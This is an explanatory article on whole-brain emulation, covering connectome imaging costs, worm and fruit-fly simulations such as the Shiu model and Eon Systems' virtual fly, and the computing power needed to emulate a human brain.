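At LICONN's speed, one microscope would take about 900,000 years to image a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Finishing in ten years would require 90,000 microscopes that never broke down. One estimate is that 30,000 electron microscopes could do it in the same time. About 1,900 microscopes as fast as Glaser's would be enough, a number a government could afford, provided that they could keep up their speed at the finer resolution.

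At PATHFINDER's rate, tracing and proofreading a human connectome would take about 18 billion hours. People could not do that much work, so the task requires software that makes almost no errors without human help. More money and manufacturing could fix the shortage of microscopes, but they would not by themselves make tracing accurate enough.

X-rays can scan much faster, because they pass through slabs of tissue 2 to 3 millimetres thick. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of laboratories in the Asia-Pacific region, has reached one cubic millimetre per minute, which would cover a human brain in a little over two years. However, its planned voxels are 300 nanometres wide, fine enough to show where cells are and where long fibres run, but too coarse to show which neurons form synapses with each other. Other researchers have used X-rays to resolve single synapses, but only in small samples under special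 conditions.

The best test of the cost claims would be a fully proofread map of 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, with its error rate measured by people who hadn't worked on it. At Schons's price, the map would cost about $2 million. If a team could make it for that much, funding would be the main obstacle to a whole mouse connectome. If it still cost tens of millions, a whole brain would cost billions, as Wellcome expected. The equivalent milestone for recording is to capture every spike from at least 90% of the neurons in a larval zebrafish over hours of varied behaviour, then map the connectome of the same fish.

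## Whether a wiring diagram is enough to predict what a brain does

Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody has emulated the worm. Computing power can't be the obstacle, because the animal has only 302 neurons. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but modellers also need to know what each connection does to the receiving neuron.

### The worm since 1986

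A 2025 essay in Asterisk, by someone who works on simulating the worm, describes a series of unfinished attempts to do so. In 2004, a team at Hiroshima University published a model of the circuits that control the worm's movement. The virtual worm reacted to a poke on the head but did little else. The team had a map of the neurons but didn't know their electrical properties, so they used machine learning to find values for them that made the model react as a real worm would.

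OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011, aimed to build a complete and realistic model of the worm, working largely from data on dead worms. David Dalrymple, then at MIT, started a project called Nemaload to study living ones. He planned to switch neurons on and off with light, many thousands of times, and record how the rest of the nervous system responded. In 2011 he wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. He abandoned Nemaload in 2012. According to the Asterisk essay, OpenWorm made no substantial progress towards a whole-brain simulation in the ten years to 2025, because the data it needed didn't exist.

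For decades, researchers could measure properties such as synapse strength only by patch clamping, which means placing a fine electrode on a neuron by hand. With effort, they can patch clamp about three neurons at once. Newer models such as BAAIWorm connect a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a simulated body. Zanichelli and colleagues report that embodied worm models now reproduce specific behaviours, but the Asterisk essay describes recent simulations as "still heavily assumption-based".

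Even measuring every synapse might miss some of the signals between neurons. In 2023, Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and published an atlas of how activity spread. Shiu and colleagues cite calcium imaging of this kind as evidence that anatomical connections alone predict the spread of activity poorly. Part of the reason is that neurons also release molecules that drift to cells the neurons don't touch, and a connectome doesn't record these signals.

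The Asterisk essay argues that an accurate simulation has become feasible because microscopes can now film activity throughout the worm's brain. It proposes recording thousands of worms and having software search for equations that fit the data. This would end the shortage of recordings but would not guarantee that the equations were the right ones.

### Different circuits with the same activity

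The Hiroshima team found one set of values that worked, but there may have been many others. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a circuit of three model neurons, based on one that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crustaceans. They varied the synapse strengths and cell properties. Many versions with very different values produced almost the same rhythm.

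A smaller example shows how this happens. Suppose neuron C spikes when its total input reaches 4. Neuron A excites it, neuron B inhibits it, and A and B are always active together. In one model, A contributes +3 and B −1. In another, A contributes +5 and B −3. The total is 2 in both, so C stays silent, and no recording of its normal activity can distinguish the models. But if a researcher silences B, the total rises to 3 in the first model and 5 in the second, so C spikes only in the second.

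Conversely, one circuit can produce different activity without any change in its wiring. If a neuromodulator lowers C's threshold from 4 to 1.5, C spikes in both models. Marder demonstrated this kind of effect in the lobster, according to the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант. A hungry fly's stronger response to sugar is another example.

A wiring diagram narrows down what a circuit could do, more for some circuits than for others. The fly is the best animal for measuring this because its connectome is complete and geneticists can switch many of its cell types on or off individually.

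### A fly brain with one free number

The 2024 model by Shiu and colleagues includes 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, all with the same properties. Each has a voltage v, which rests at −52 millivolts, and an input variable g, which fades within a few milliseconds:

20 · dv/dt = −(v + 52) + g

5 · dg/dt = −g

Time is in milliseconds. When v reaches −45, the neuron spikes and resets. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, g in each neuron it connects to changes by

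Δg = s · n · 0.275 millivolts

where n is the number of synapses in the connection and s is +1 for excitation or −1 for inhibition. The connectome supplies n, and s comes from the neuron's predicted neurotransmitter.

According to these equations, one spike through a connection of ten synapses raises the receiving neuron's voltage by at most 0.43 millivolts. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so about 160 excitatory synapses would have to be active at once to make a resting neuron spike. Neurons in the model, like those in a brain, mostly respond to many inputs that arrive close together.

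The modellers took every number from earlier research except one constant, 0.275. They chose that value so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would make MN9, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. The model's response to sugar is therefore not an independent test of the model. But the response also depends on the wiring. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 when the modellers shuffled those strengths at random.

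The better tests concern results that the modellers hadn't used to choose the constant. Earlier work had linked one class of fly taste neuron, identified by the receptor Ir94e, to attraction. The model predicted that activating these neurons would inhibit MN9, though not enough to cancel a strong taste of sugar. When the team activated them with light in living flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar but still responded to strong sugar. Activating bitter-sensing neurons suppressed the response to both, also as predicted.

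A test on grooming shows that a simulation can predict more than synapse counts alone. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect to a cell called aBN1, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, only the first group strongly activated aBN1, and recordings from flies confirmed this, though the synapse counts might suggest that both groups would activate it. The second group also excites three neurons that appear to inhibit aBN1, which may explain the difference. Silencing those three in the model allows aBN1 to respond, but nobody had tested this explanation in flies when the paper came out.

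The model's failures have identifiable causes too. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but the model does not predict this. Phantom inhibits a neuron called Scapula, which in turn inhibits a neuron that helps to drive MN9. In a living brain, Phantom may work by quieting Scapula. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so Scapula has no activity for Phantom to suppress. Another cell type, Usnea, is necessary for feeding in flies but not in the model. Blocking neuropeptide processing in Usnea cells affected flies much as silencing Usnea did, so Usnea probably works through molecules that the model leaves out.

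Shiu and colleagues also changed their assumptions to see which ones mattered. Making every synapse 30% stronger or weaker reduced overall accuracy from 91% to 88% or 85%. Halving inhibition or increasing it by 50% lowered accuracy by two or three points. Treating glutamate as excitatory instead of inhibitory did much more damage, because bitter tastes then no longer suppressed feeding. For these circuits, whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory seems to matter more than its exact strength.

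### What the 95% figure means

The 2024 paper on the model reports that 91% of 164 predictions agreed with experiments. Many press reports in 2026 gave the model's accuracy as 95%, an overall figure that does not appear in the paper. Futurism, for example, said the 2024 research predicted the simulated fly's motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. Троицкий вариант traces the figure to announcements by Eon Systems, a company that built a virtual fly around the model.

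The 95% may come from the paper's largest experiment, though nobody appears to have confirmed this. The team predicted whether activating each of 106 types of neuron from the fly's feeding region would move the proboscis, then tested the predictions in living flies.

| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

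The model was right about 101 of the 106 types of neuron, or 95%. But most of these types don't move the proboscis, so a model that always predicted "no" would have been right for 92 of them, or 87%. The model found 10 of the 14 types that do move it, with one false alarm, which is more informative than its overall accuracy. On the predictions outside this experiment, its accuracy was 84%.

These percentages measure how accurately the model made yes-or-no predictions about two reflexes, feeding and antennal grooming. The predictions mostly concern what happens when an experimenter activates or silences one type of cell. The results are impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but they don't measure how closely it resembles a fly, because the 164 predictions don't cover walking, flight, courtship or learning.

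### Fitting the missing numbers

Modellers can set the unknown properties of neurons by finding values that make the circuit do its job, rather than by guessing. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled 64 cell types from the fly's visual system. They fixed the network's connections according to the connectome, then trained it to detect motion by adjusting the unknown properties of the cells and synapses. The network had 734 adjustable parameters, compared with one in the model by Shiu and colleagues.

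The network was trained without any recordings of neurons, yet its activity agreed with measurements from about 25 independent studies, according to Троицкий вариант. This is good evidence that wiring and purpose together can determine a great deal about a circuit. Many sets of values would fit the wiring, but apparently far fewer would also let the circuit detect motion.

The method requires modellers to specify a task, and most of the brain has no obvious one. Motion vision is also a favourable case because the same small pattern of wiring repeats across the fly's eye. Patrick Mineault, who writes a newsletter on neuroscience and AI, notes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that flies have very similar brains and that their wiring largely determines function, whereas learning determines much of what happens in a mammal's cortex. Success in the fly's eye is therefore weak evidence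 about human brains, because two people with much the same anatomy can know entirely different things.

### The virtual fly of March 2026

In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and then ate. Flickering dots beside the fly represented its brain activity. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote that Eon had "uploaded a fruit fly".

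Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how a team that included Philip Shiu, the 2024 model's lead author, connected his model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of the fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes signals from the body's senses to the brain model, calculates the brain's response, reads the activity of a few selected neurons and uses that activity to direct the body. Most of those neurons are descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord.

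| Part of the demonstration | What the connectome supplied | What engineers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to taste and dust | The path from sensory neurons to command neurons | Rules for how strongly each event activates the senses |
| Steering and speed | The activity of three kinds of descending neuron | A conversion from their activity to turning and speed, chosen by hand |
| Leg movements in walking and grooming | Nothing | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
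| Vision | The wiring of the Lappalainen model | Its training, and a link to the brain model that barely affects behaviour |

The simulated fly has no nerve cord. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay written two weeks after the release, argues that a script of a few simple rules could have produced much the same video. NeuroMechFly's developers had already shown their virtual body doing similar things without a connectome.

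Despite this objection, the brain model did carry activity from taste neurons to MN9, along a path that Shiu and colleagues had partly tested in living flies. But the video added no new evidence about the brain, because it didn't compare the connectome with anything simpler. In its technical account, Eon describes the visual activity as somewhat "decorative" and warns against treating the fly as proof that structure alone can recover an animal's whole range of behaviour.

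Andregg defended the claim by saying that uploading comes in degrees. But according to the essay, this definition makes the 2024 model a partial upload too, along with every other model that used some anatomical data. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the virtual fly was an emulation of a few pathways at the level of point neurons, attached to a simulation of the rest of the animal.

Eon had not published a peer-reviewed paper on the virtual fly by mid-October, according to Троицкий вариант. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company had announced plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. No complete mouse connectome exists yet.

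In September 2026, the release of the male fly's connectome by Janelia Research Campus led to many hobby projects in which a "fly brain" played Doom, Minecraft or the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault looked at those whose source code he could find and concluded that most don't demonstrate a full loop from sensing to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber project said it was overtrained on one song and didn't work on others, which suggests it learned a sequence and made little use of visual input. Other projects placed a flexible trained network on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome's own weights by backpropagation, and with enough training of either kind, the original wiring may have little effect on behaviour.

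### The digital sphinx

Two and a half weeks after Eon's video, Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington released a preprint that made this point by turning the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* into an artificial network and connecting it to the body of a virtual fly. The researchers called the result a "digital sphinx", after the mythical creature made from parts of several others.

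Signals from the fly's body entered the worm network, whose activity passed through a small additional network, the decoder, to the fly's legs. The researchers trained the decoder by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reproducing the gait of real flies. The sphinx learned to walk, and according to Троицкий вариант, its joint movements, the coordination of its six legs and the rhythmic activity of its "neurons" all looked realistic.

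The arrangement makes no biological sense, because a worm has no legs and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. The worm's connectome was useful only because it generated activity rich enough for the decoder to use.

A simplified calculation shows how little a decoder may need. Suppose that each leg has to swing back and forth with the same rhythm but its own timing φ. For any φ,

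cos(ωt − φ) = cos φ · cos ωt + sin φ · sin ωt

so two rhythmic signals, cos ωt and sin ωt, are enough to drive all six legs. The decoder only has to learn how much of each signal to send to each leg. It doesn't matter whether the two signals come from a fly, a worm or a pair of pendulums.

The sphinx shows that lifelike behaviour doesn't validate a brain model when a trained component connects the model to the body. Brunton's group proposes that a model should count as an emulation only if its parts keep their biological meaning, and no worm neuron in the sphinx had anything like its original role.

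Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, used the fly's connectome as the architecture of a network and trained it to move a virtual fly. They report that it learned from less experience than networks with other architectures. If that result holds, fly wiring is a helpful starting point for controlling a fly's body, which would interest engineers who want to borrow ideas from brains. But a network can learn faster because of its wiring and still work differently from a fly.

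### An untrained brain and nerve cord

One way to avoid the sphinx's problem is to leave the model untrained. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026), an October preprint, describes a model of 172,433 neurons built from a connectome of a female fly's brain and nerve cord. The model keeps all the values that Shiu and colleagues used, including the 0.275 fitted to a different fly.

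Before putting the model in a body, the researchers tested 15 pathways with known roles and wrote down in advance what would count as success. They also ran each test on a rewired network, in which every neuron kept its number of connections and their signs but had different partners. Seven pathways passed, meaning that the real wiring produced the expected response and the rewired network didn't. These seven included the sugar and bitter pathways, the visual neurons that trigger escape, and a command for grooming with the front legs.

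In general, a pathway could activate its target if it supplied at least 2% of the target's input synapses. This rule is useful for judging when a wiring diagram might be sufficient, but it comes from a small number of pathways and depends on the model's synaptic strength and threshold.

Several of the model's failures show what the connectome lacks. When something looms over a fly, a neuron called the giant fibre triggers a jump by activating a leg motor neuron. In the model, the giant fibre responded to looming but the motor neuron didn't. In a real fly, gap junctions help carry this signal, and they don't appear in the connectome. When the researchers added a connection by hand to replace the missing junctions, the motor neuron responded.

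Steering failed for another reason. In a living fly, the neuron DNa02 turns the body towards its own side by shortening the strides of the legs there. In the model without background activity, DNa02 had no firing to suppress, so it could only increase activity, which turned the virtual fly the wrong way. With some background activity, DNa02 began to suppress the legs on its own side, although the effect narrowly missed the threshold the researchers had set.

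Shiu and colleagues had chosen 0.275 so that activating the sugar neurons 100 times a second would drive MN9 hard. With the same constant in the new connectome, MN9 did not respond to activation at that rate, and it fired fewer than two spikes per second when the rate was doubled. Part of the reason may be that software found different numbers of synapses in the two sets of images. Minnick and colleagues note that in one part of the new brain it found only about a fifth as many output synapses per cell as in an earlier map. A constant fitted to one connectome may therefore partly compensate for how software counted that connectome's synapses.

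Minnick and colleagues then put the model into NeuroMechFly and released 20 virtual flies, each with different random inputs, into nine arenas with 32 odour sources behind walls. On average, the flies reached 95% of the sources. This figure is unrelated to the one reported in the press for the 2024 model. Flies with rewired networks reached 18%, and flies without the mushroom body, the region involved in learning about smells, reached about 11%. A fly that repeated a successful fly's leg commands from a slightly different starting direction, without using its senses, reached 2%.

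Eon's video lacked this comparison with rewired networks. However, the connectome contributed less to the navigation than the 95% suggests. The researchers wrote a rule that calculated which way to turn from the difference in odour between left and right. The mushroom body supplied a single number, which determined whether the fly turned towards or away from the odour, and how strongly. In one arena, the researchers replaced the mushroom body with a constant output, and every fly reached every source. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that the connectome computes the turn.

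The result on learning is more interesting because it depends on activity inside the network. A smell activates 5 to 10% of a real fly's Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom body. In the model it activated 68%, and once the network was active, those cells kept firing without any smell. Weakening one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength brought the response to most smells into or near the natural range.

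A punishment signal then weakened the outputs of the active Kenyon cells. In the original network, simulated flies learned to avoid the odour even when they received the punishment without it, because the cells were firing anyway. In the adjusted network, only flies that had experienced the odour and the punishment together avoided the odour, as one would expect of a real fly. Both networks had the same wiring diagram, but whether the fly could associate an odour with a punishment depended on one multiplier that the diagram doesn't contain.

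### Which experiments would decide

To distinguish models that agree under ordinary conditions, researchers have to intervene, for example by silencing a neuron, as with neuron B in the three-neuron example. Minnick and colleagues make three predictions that interventions could test. Pathways that supply a few percent of a target's synapses should activate it, while those that supply a hundredth of that should fail. Steering by DNa01 and DNa02 should depend on ongoing activity in the leg circuits. And if a fly's Kenyon cells were kept active without an odour, punishment alone should make the fly avoid the odour later.

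Combinations of changes would be a more demanding test. A model may correctly predict the effect of silencing neuron A or neuron B alone but fail when both are silenced, because one neuron often compensates for the loss of another. Testing the same animal when hungry and when fed would show whether the model can do without neuromodulators, and testing it before and after learning would show whether the model needs rules for plasticity. Modellers would have to commit to their predictions before seeing the results, because they could adjust a model with hundreds of parameters to fit almost any finding afterwards.

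Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting recordings, wiring and molecular data from the same individuals in worms, larval zebrafish and flies, then finding out which details a model needs. *C. elegans* is the natural place to start. Researchers could build a model from one worm's connectome and use it to predict how the rest of the nervous system responds when they stimulate or silence each of the 302 neurons, alone and in selected pairs. They would then run the same experiments in living worms.

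The score would need two comparisons. One is a model with the same number of connections but with the neurons' partners shuffled, which would show how much the real wiring contributes. The other is a second living worm, because no model should have to predict an animal better than another member of its species does. If a model built from wiring alone matched the second worm, a wiring diagram would be enough for *C. elegans*. If it fell short until modellers fitted it to recordings of living neurons, emulating a mammal would be much harder, because nobody knows how to make such recordings throughout a mammal's brain.

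## How much biological detail a simulation needs and what it costs to run

The 2024 fly model uses the same simple equations for every neuron, yet it predicted much of what the feeding circuit does. Nobody knows whether such simple neurons would be enough for a human brain. As Zanichelli and colleagues point out, Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on the level of detail. (An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication.) El Capitan, one of the fastest supercomputers of 2025, performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. That is more than enough for the lowest estimate, but the highest would require more than 500 billion such machines.

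### Neuron models

In electrical terms, the equation of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is

C · dV/dt = −g₀(V − V₀) + I

where I is the input current, C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge, and g₀ sets how easily charge leaks out. The equation doesn't produce spikes, so modellers add the threshold and reset as a separate rule.

In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a model in which spikes arise from the equations, based on experiments with the giant axon of the squid. An axon's membrane contains channels that let sodium or potassium ions through, and these channels open and close as the voltage changes. The model adds a current for each kind:

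C · dV/dt = −g₀(V − V₀) − g₁m³h(V − V₁) − g₂n⁴(V − V₂) + I

dn/dt = α(V)(1 − n) − β(V)n

Here m³h is the fraction of open sodium channels, and n⁴ is the fraction of open potassium channels. The variables m and h follow equations of the same form as n, with different α and β. Sodium pulls the voltage up towards V₁, and potassium pulls it down towards V₂.

At rest, m is about 0.05 and h about 0.6, so roughly one sodium channel in 13,000 is open. When input raises the voltage, m rises quickly while h falls slowly. If m reaches 0.9 before h has changed much, 44% of the sodium channels are open and the voltage rises sharply. Then h falls, n rises, and the voltage drops again. The shape of the spike and the short pause before the next one follow from these equations.

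A multi-compartment model adds currents between neighbouring segments. For segment k:

C · dVₖ/dt = (channel and input currents in segment k) + G(Vₖ₋₁ − Vₖ) + G(Vₖ₊₁ − Vₖ)

where G sets how easily current flows between segments. The position of a synapse then matters. Suppose that two inputs of 2 units arrive together and the neuron spikes at 4. A point neuron adds them and spikes. In a compartment model, each branch might pass on half of its input, but produce a local spike worth 5 units if its own input reaches 3. Two inputs on the same branch then deliver 5 units to the cell body and the neuron spikes. On separate branches they deliver 1 unit each, and it stays silent.

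Zanichelli and colleagues collected estimates of how much computation the models need. They included the Izhikevich model, which reproduces bursts and other spike patterns without representing ion channels.

| Neuron model | Changing quantities per neuron | Operations per millisecond | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1 | 4–40 | Bursts, ion channels, branches |
| Izhikevich | 2 | 10–40 with coarse time steps, up to thousands with fine ones | Ion channels, branches |
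| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | 4 or more | A few hundred to well over 1,000 | Branches |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, five compartments | 20 or more | About 3,450 | Most of the branching, and the chemistry inside the cell |

Some neuron models have thousands of compartments, though two to five may often be enough to capture the main effects of branching. The most detailed simulations use molecular dynamics programs, which follow individual atoms. These programs typically cover picoseconds to nanoseconds, and at most a few microseconds, whereas an ion channel can take milliseconds or longer to open. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect them to supply numbers for coarser models, not to simulate brains.

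Each added detail also requires a measurement. A connectome may provide some of these measurements. Holler and colleagues found in 2021 that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. Electron microscope images do not show the number of ion channels in each stretch of membrane, so anyone building a compartment model from those images alone would have to guess it.

### Imitating one cortical neuron

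In 2021, Beniaguev, Segev and London tried to measure the complexity of a single pyramidal neuron, a common type of cortical cell with long branches. They trained artificial neural networks to predict the neuron's spikes from its synaptic inputs. Accurate predictions required a deep network rather than a single layer of artificial units.

*Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares human and rat neurons by the same method. Networks with 128 units per layer predicted the human neuron less accurately than the rat neuron at every depth tested. The paper attributes the difference to the human cell's larger, more complex branches and its NMDA receptors. These receptors pass more current when the voltage around them is already high, so nearby inputs reinforce each other, much like the two inputs on one branch in the example above.

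These results are good evidence that a point neuron leaves out some of what a pyramidal neuron does, but they do not mean that emulating a brain requires a deep network for each of its 86 billion neurons. The networks in both studies imitated detailed computer models of neurons, which may themselves be wrong. The depth of a network also depends on how well its units suit the task, so a model with a few compartments might do the same job with much less computation. Only about 16 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cortex, where pyramidal cells are found.

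The results also do not show whether the extra complexity affects behaviour. A network that predicts every spike to the millisecond must reproduce differences that may not affect the rest of the brain.

### Frozen synapses

Synapses change with use, on several timescales. The Tsodyks–Markram model covers the fastest changes by treating a synapse as a store of resources that spikes use up. If x is the fraction still in the store and u the share of it that each spike uses, a spike has an effect of A · u · x, and the store changes by

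x ← x − u · x at each spike,  dx/dt = (1 − x)/τ between spikes

With u = 0.5, three spikes in quick succession have effects of 0.5A, 0.25A and 0.125A. The store refills after a pause and the synapse returns to normal, so this kind of change can't hold a lasting memory.

Lasting memories depend on long-term plasticity, which most large simulations leave out. Zanichelli and colleagues omit it from both scenarios for which they estimate computing requirements, and acknowledge that such emulations couldn't form new memories. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain but kept its synapses fixed because, they explain, there isn't enough biological evidence to set plasticity parameters across a whole brain.

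An emulation with frozen synapses could hold a thought only while the right neurons stayed active, and would then lose it permanently. A language model with frozen weights can still use the earlier part of a conversation because that text remains in its input.

Modellers do have rules for long-term plasticity. The best known is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron spikes shortly before the receiving one and weakens it if the order is reversed:

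Δw = +A · e^(−d/τ) if the sender spikes first,  Δw = −A · e^(−d/τ) if the receiver spikes first

where d is the time between the two spikes. With τ = 20 milliseconds and a gap of 10, the change is 0.61A in either direction.

A rule for pairs of spikes is ambiguous when there are more than two spikes. Suppose the sender spikes at 0 and 20 milliseconds and the receiver at 10. If every pair counts, the gain from the first pair cancels the loss from the second and the synapse stays the same. If the first pair blocks the second, the synapse gains 0.61A. Experiments with isolated pairs can't show which happens, and neurons in a living brain rarely spike in isolated pairs. More elaborate rules depend on several spikes at once, or on the calcium that enters the synapse, but they have more parameters to measure.

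Changes over hours and days are the least understood, because they involve long chains of molecular reactions that are hard to observe in living tissue. The microscopes that can show every synapse in a piece of brain require dead tissue, so researchers can't use them to look at the same synapse again the next day.

Small errors in such a rule would also accumulate. If a synapse should stay constant but the rule strengthens it by 1% an hour, it will be 27% too strong after a day and more than five times too strong after a week. A model with frozen synapses never drifts this way, so a good result over a few seconds is little evidence that an emulation could learn for a year.

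### Operations and memory

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. For 70 million neurons, that comes to between 2 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and one to two terabytes of memory. One Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip could do the calculations, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take four to eight chips.

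The estimate of operations seems to leave out synapses. In the data published with the 2025 report, a five-compartment neuron takes 3.45 million operations per second, which is already near the top of the range. Each Tsodyks–Markram synapse adds 80,000, or eight in each of 10,000 time steps per second. If each mouse neuron has 2,000 synapses, the whole brain needs about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. That would be roughly 40 times the top of the range, but still within reach of a modest cluster.

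The same data give the figure for a human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses:

neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10⁴ ≈ 1.36 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, and synapses account for 98% of it. Zanichelli and colleagues compare this with xAI's Colossus cluster, whose first 100,000 H100 chips could in theory perform over 10²⁰ operations per second. But that speed depends on circuits designed to multiply large, dense tables of numbers, which suit language models better than scattered spikes. Without those circuits, 100,000 H100s can perform about 6.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, about half of what the emulation needs.

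Reading memory is a tighter limit than arithmetic. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes (four 32-bit numbers), the brain's synapses fill 2.7 petabytes. A simulation that updates every synapse at every step has to read all 2.7 petabytes 10,000 times a second. The table shows how many H100s the arithmetic, storage and memory reads would each require, given that one chip performs 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second, holds 80 gigabytes and reads about 3.35 terabytes per second.

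| Task | Chips needed if every synapse updates at every step | Chips needed if synapses update only when a spike arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the calculations | 210,000 | 4,700 |
| Reading the synapses from memory | 8 million | 800 |
| Holding the synapses in memory | 34,000 | 34,000 |

The last column assumes an event-driven method, with one spike per synapse per second and 100 operations per update. This method works because the state of a simple synapse decays along a known curve between spikes, so a program can calculate it when the next spike arrives and skip the steps in between. This requires far less computation and far fewer memory reads, but storing the synapses takes as much memory as before, so memory capacity then determines how big the machine must be.

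By Zanichelli and colleagues' own figures, the event-driven method can reduce the total operations for simulating a human brain by a factor of at most about 46, because the neurons still update at every step, which takes 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. This is less than the several orders of magnitude they expect even with five-compartment neurons.

Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than processing speed. El Capitan performs about 42,000 times as many operations per second as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory. Adding long-term plasticity would require still more memory, because each synapse would need extra numbers to record its recent history.

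Communication between chips is another limit. In the simulation by Feng and colleagues, messages carrying spikes between processes averaged 357 bytes, while supercomputer links typically need packets of several kilobytes to approach full speed. Their program sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, about 1% of the theoretical peak of the 18,432 computing nodes it used.

Feng and colleagues save memory by not storing synapses. When a neuron spikes, the program regenerates that neuron's connections with a random number generator, using the same starting number each time to get the same connections. In a test on a small part of the model, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22% of the original. But the method works only because the connections are random and never change. A real connectome has to be stored, and so does the new strength of any synapse changed by learning.

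### Copying and matching

Copying a brain takes much more computing power than matching what it can do. In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith estimated for the foundation Open Philanthropy that about 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. The five-compartment emulation needs 14,000 times as many.

A system that only has to match the brain's performance can use any method that gives the right answers, but an emulation has to calculate the voltage of every compartment every tenth of a millisecond, whether or not it affects what the person does next. Similarly, a computer can add two numbers in one operation, but it would need many thousands of operations to simulate the currents in each transistor of a pocket calculator adding the same numbers.

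The two estimates also depend on different unknowns. Carlsmith's estimate assumes software that might be very hard to write. Emulation software is comparatively simple, but the level of detail it needs is unknown. If the brain could be emulated well with point neurons whose synapses need computation only when a spike arrives, the gap between the estimates would be much smaller. If each neuron fired once per second, 170 trillion synapses would receive 1.7 × 10¹⁴ spikes per second, and a handful of operations for each spike would bring the total to around 10¹⁵ operations per second.

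### Brain-sized simulations

Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005 to rebuild mammalian brains in software from detailed model neurons. In 2009 he said that a human brain could be built within ten years. By 2015 the project had published a model of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. The Human Brain Project, a much larger European programme that Markram initially led, ran from 2013 to 2023 and did not produce a simulated human brain. Futurism's *Computer Brain* says it "fell largely flat" despite its government funding. That is fair about the original ambition but harsh on the project's tools, some of which researchers still use through EBRAINS, the research platform it left behind.

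A shortage of computing power doesn't fully explain the outcome, because researchers could already run networks far larger than any whose wiring they knew. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists several large simulations from those years and earlier. One, on Japan's K computer, had 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses, though it took 41 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity.

Simulations have since reached the size of a human brain, but the most detailed recent one is much smaller. Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, describes a model of a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions. Each neuron has branches divided into many compartments. The modellers took the properties of cells and the connections between regions from the institute's databases. They couldn't copy the wiring neuron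 by neuron because nobody has mapped it.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Type of neuron | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku (2025) | Almost 10 million | 26 billion | Many compartments | Measured cell types and links between regions |
| Digital Brain (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | Brain scans, which give the chance of a connection |
| Projection for JUPITER (2025) | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Point | Random |
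| CerebroSim (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | Brain scans, with random connections within them |

The projection for JUPITER, a German supercomputer, comes from *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025). Futurism describes the work as matching the 20 billion neurons of the human cerebral cortex. The largest network that Golosio and colleagues report running had about 230 million neurons, on 1,024 chips of another machine. To estimate what bigger networks would require, they had four chips each build their share of such a network without simulating it. The network is a sensible test of software, but it has only two kinds of neuron, excitatory and inhibitory, and their random connections have little in common with the wiring of a cortex.

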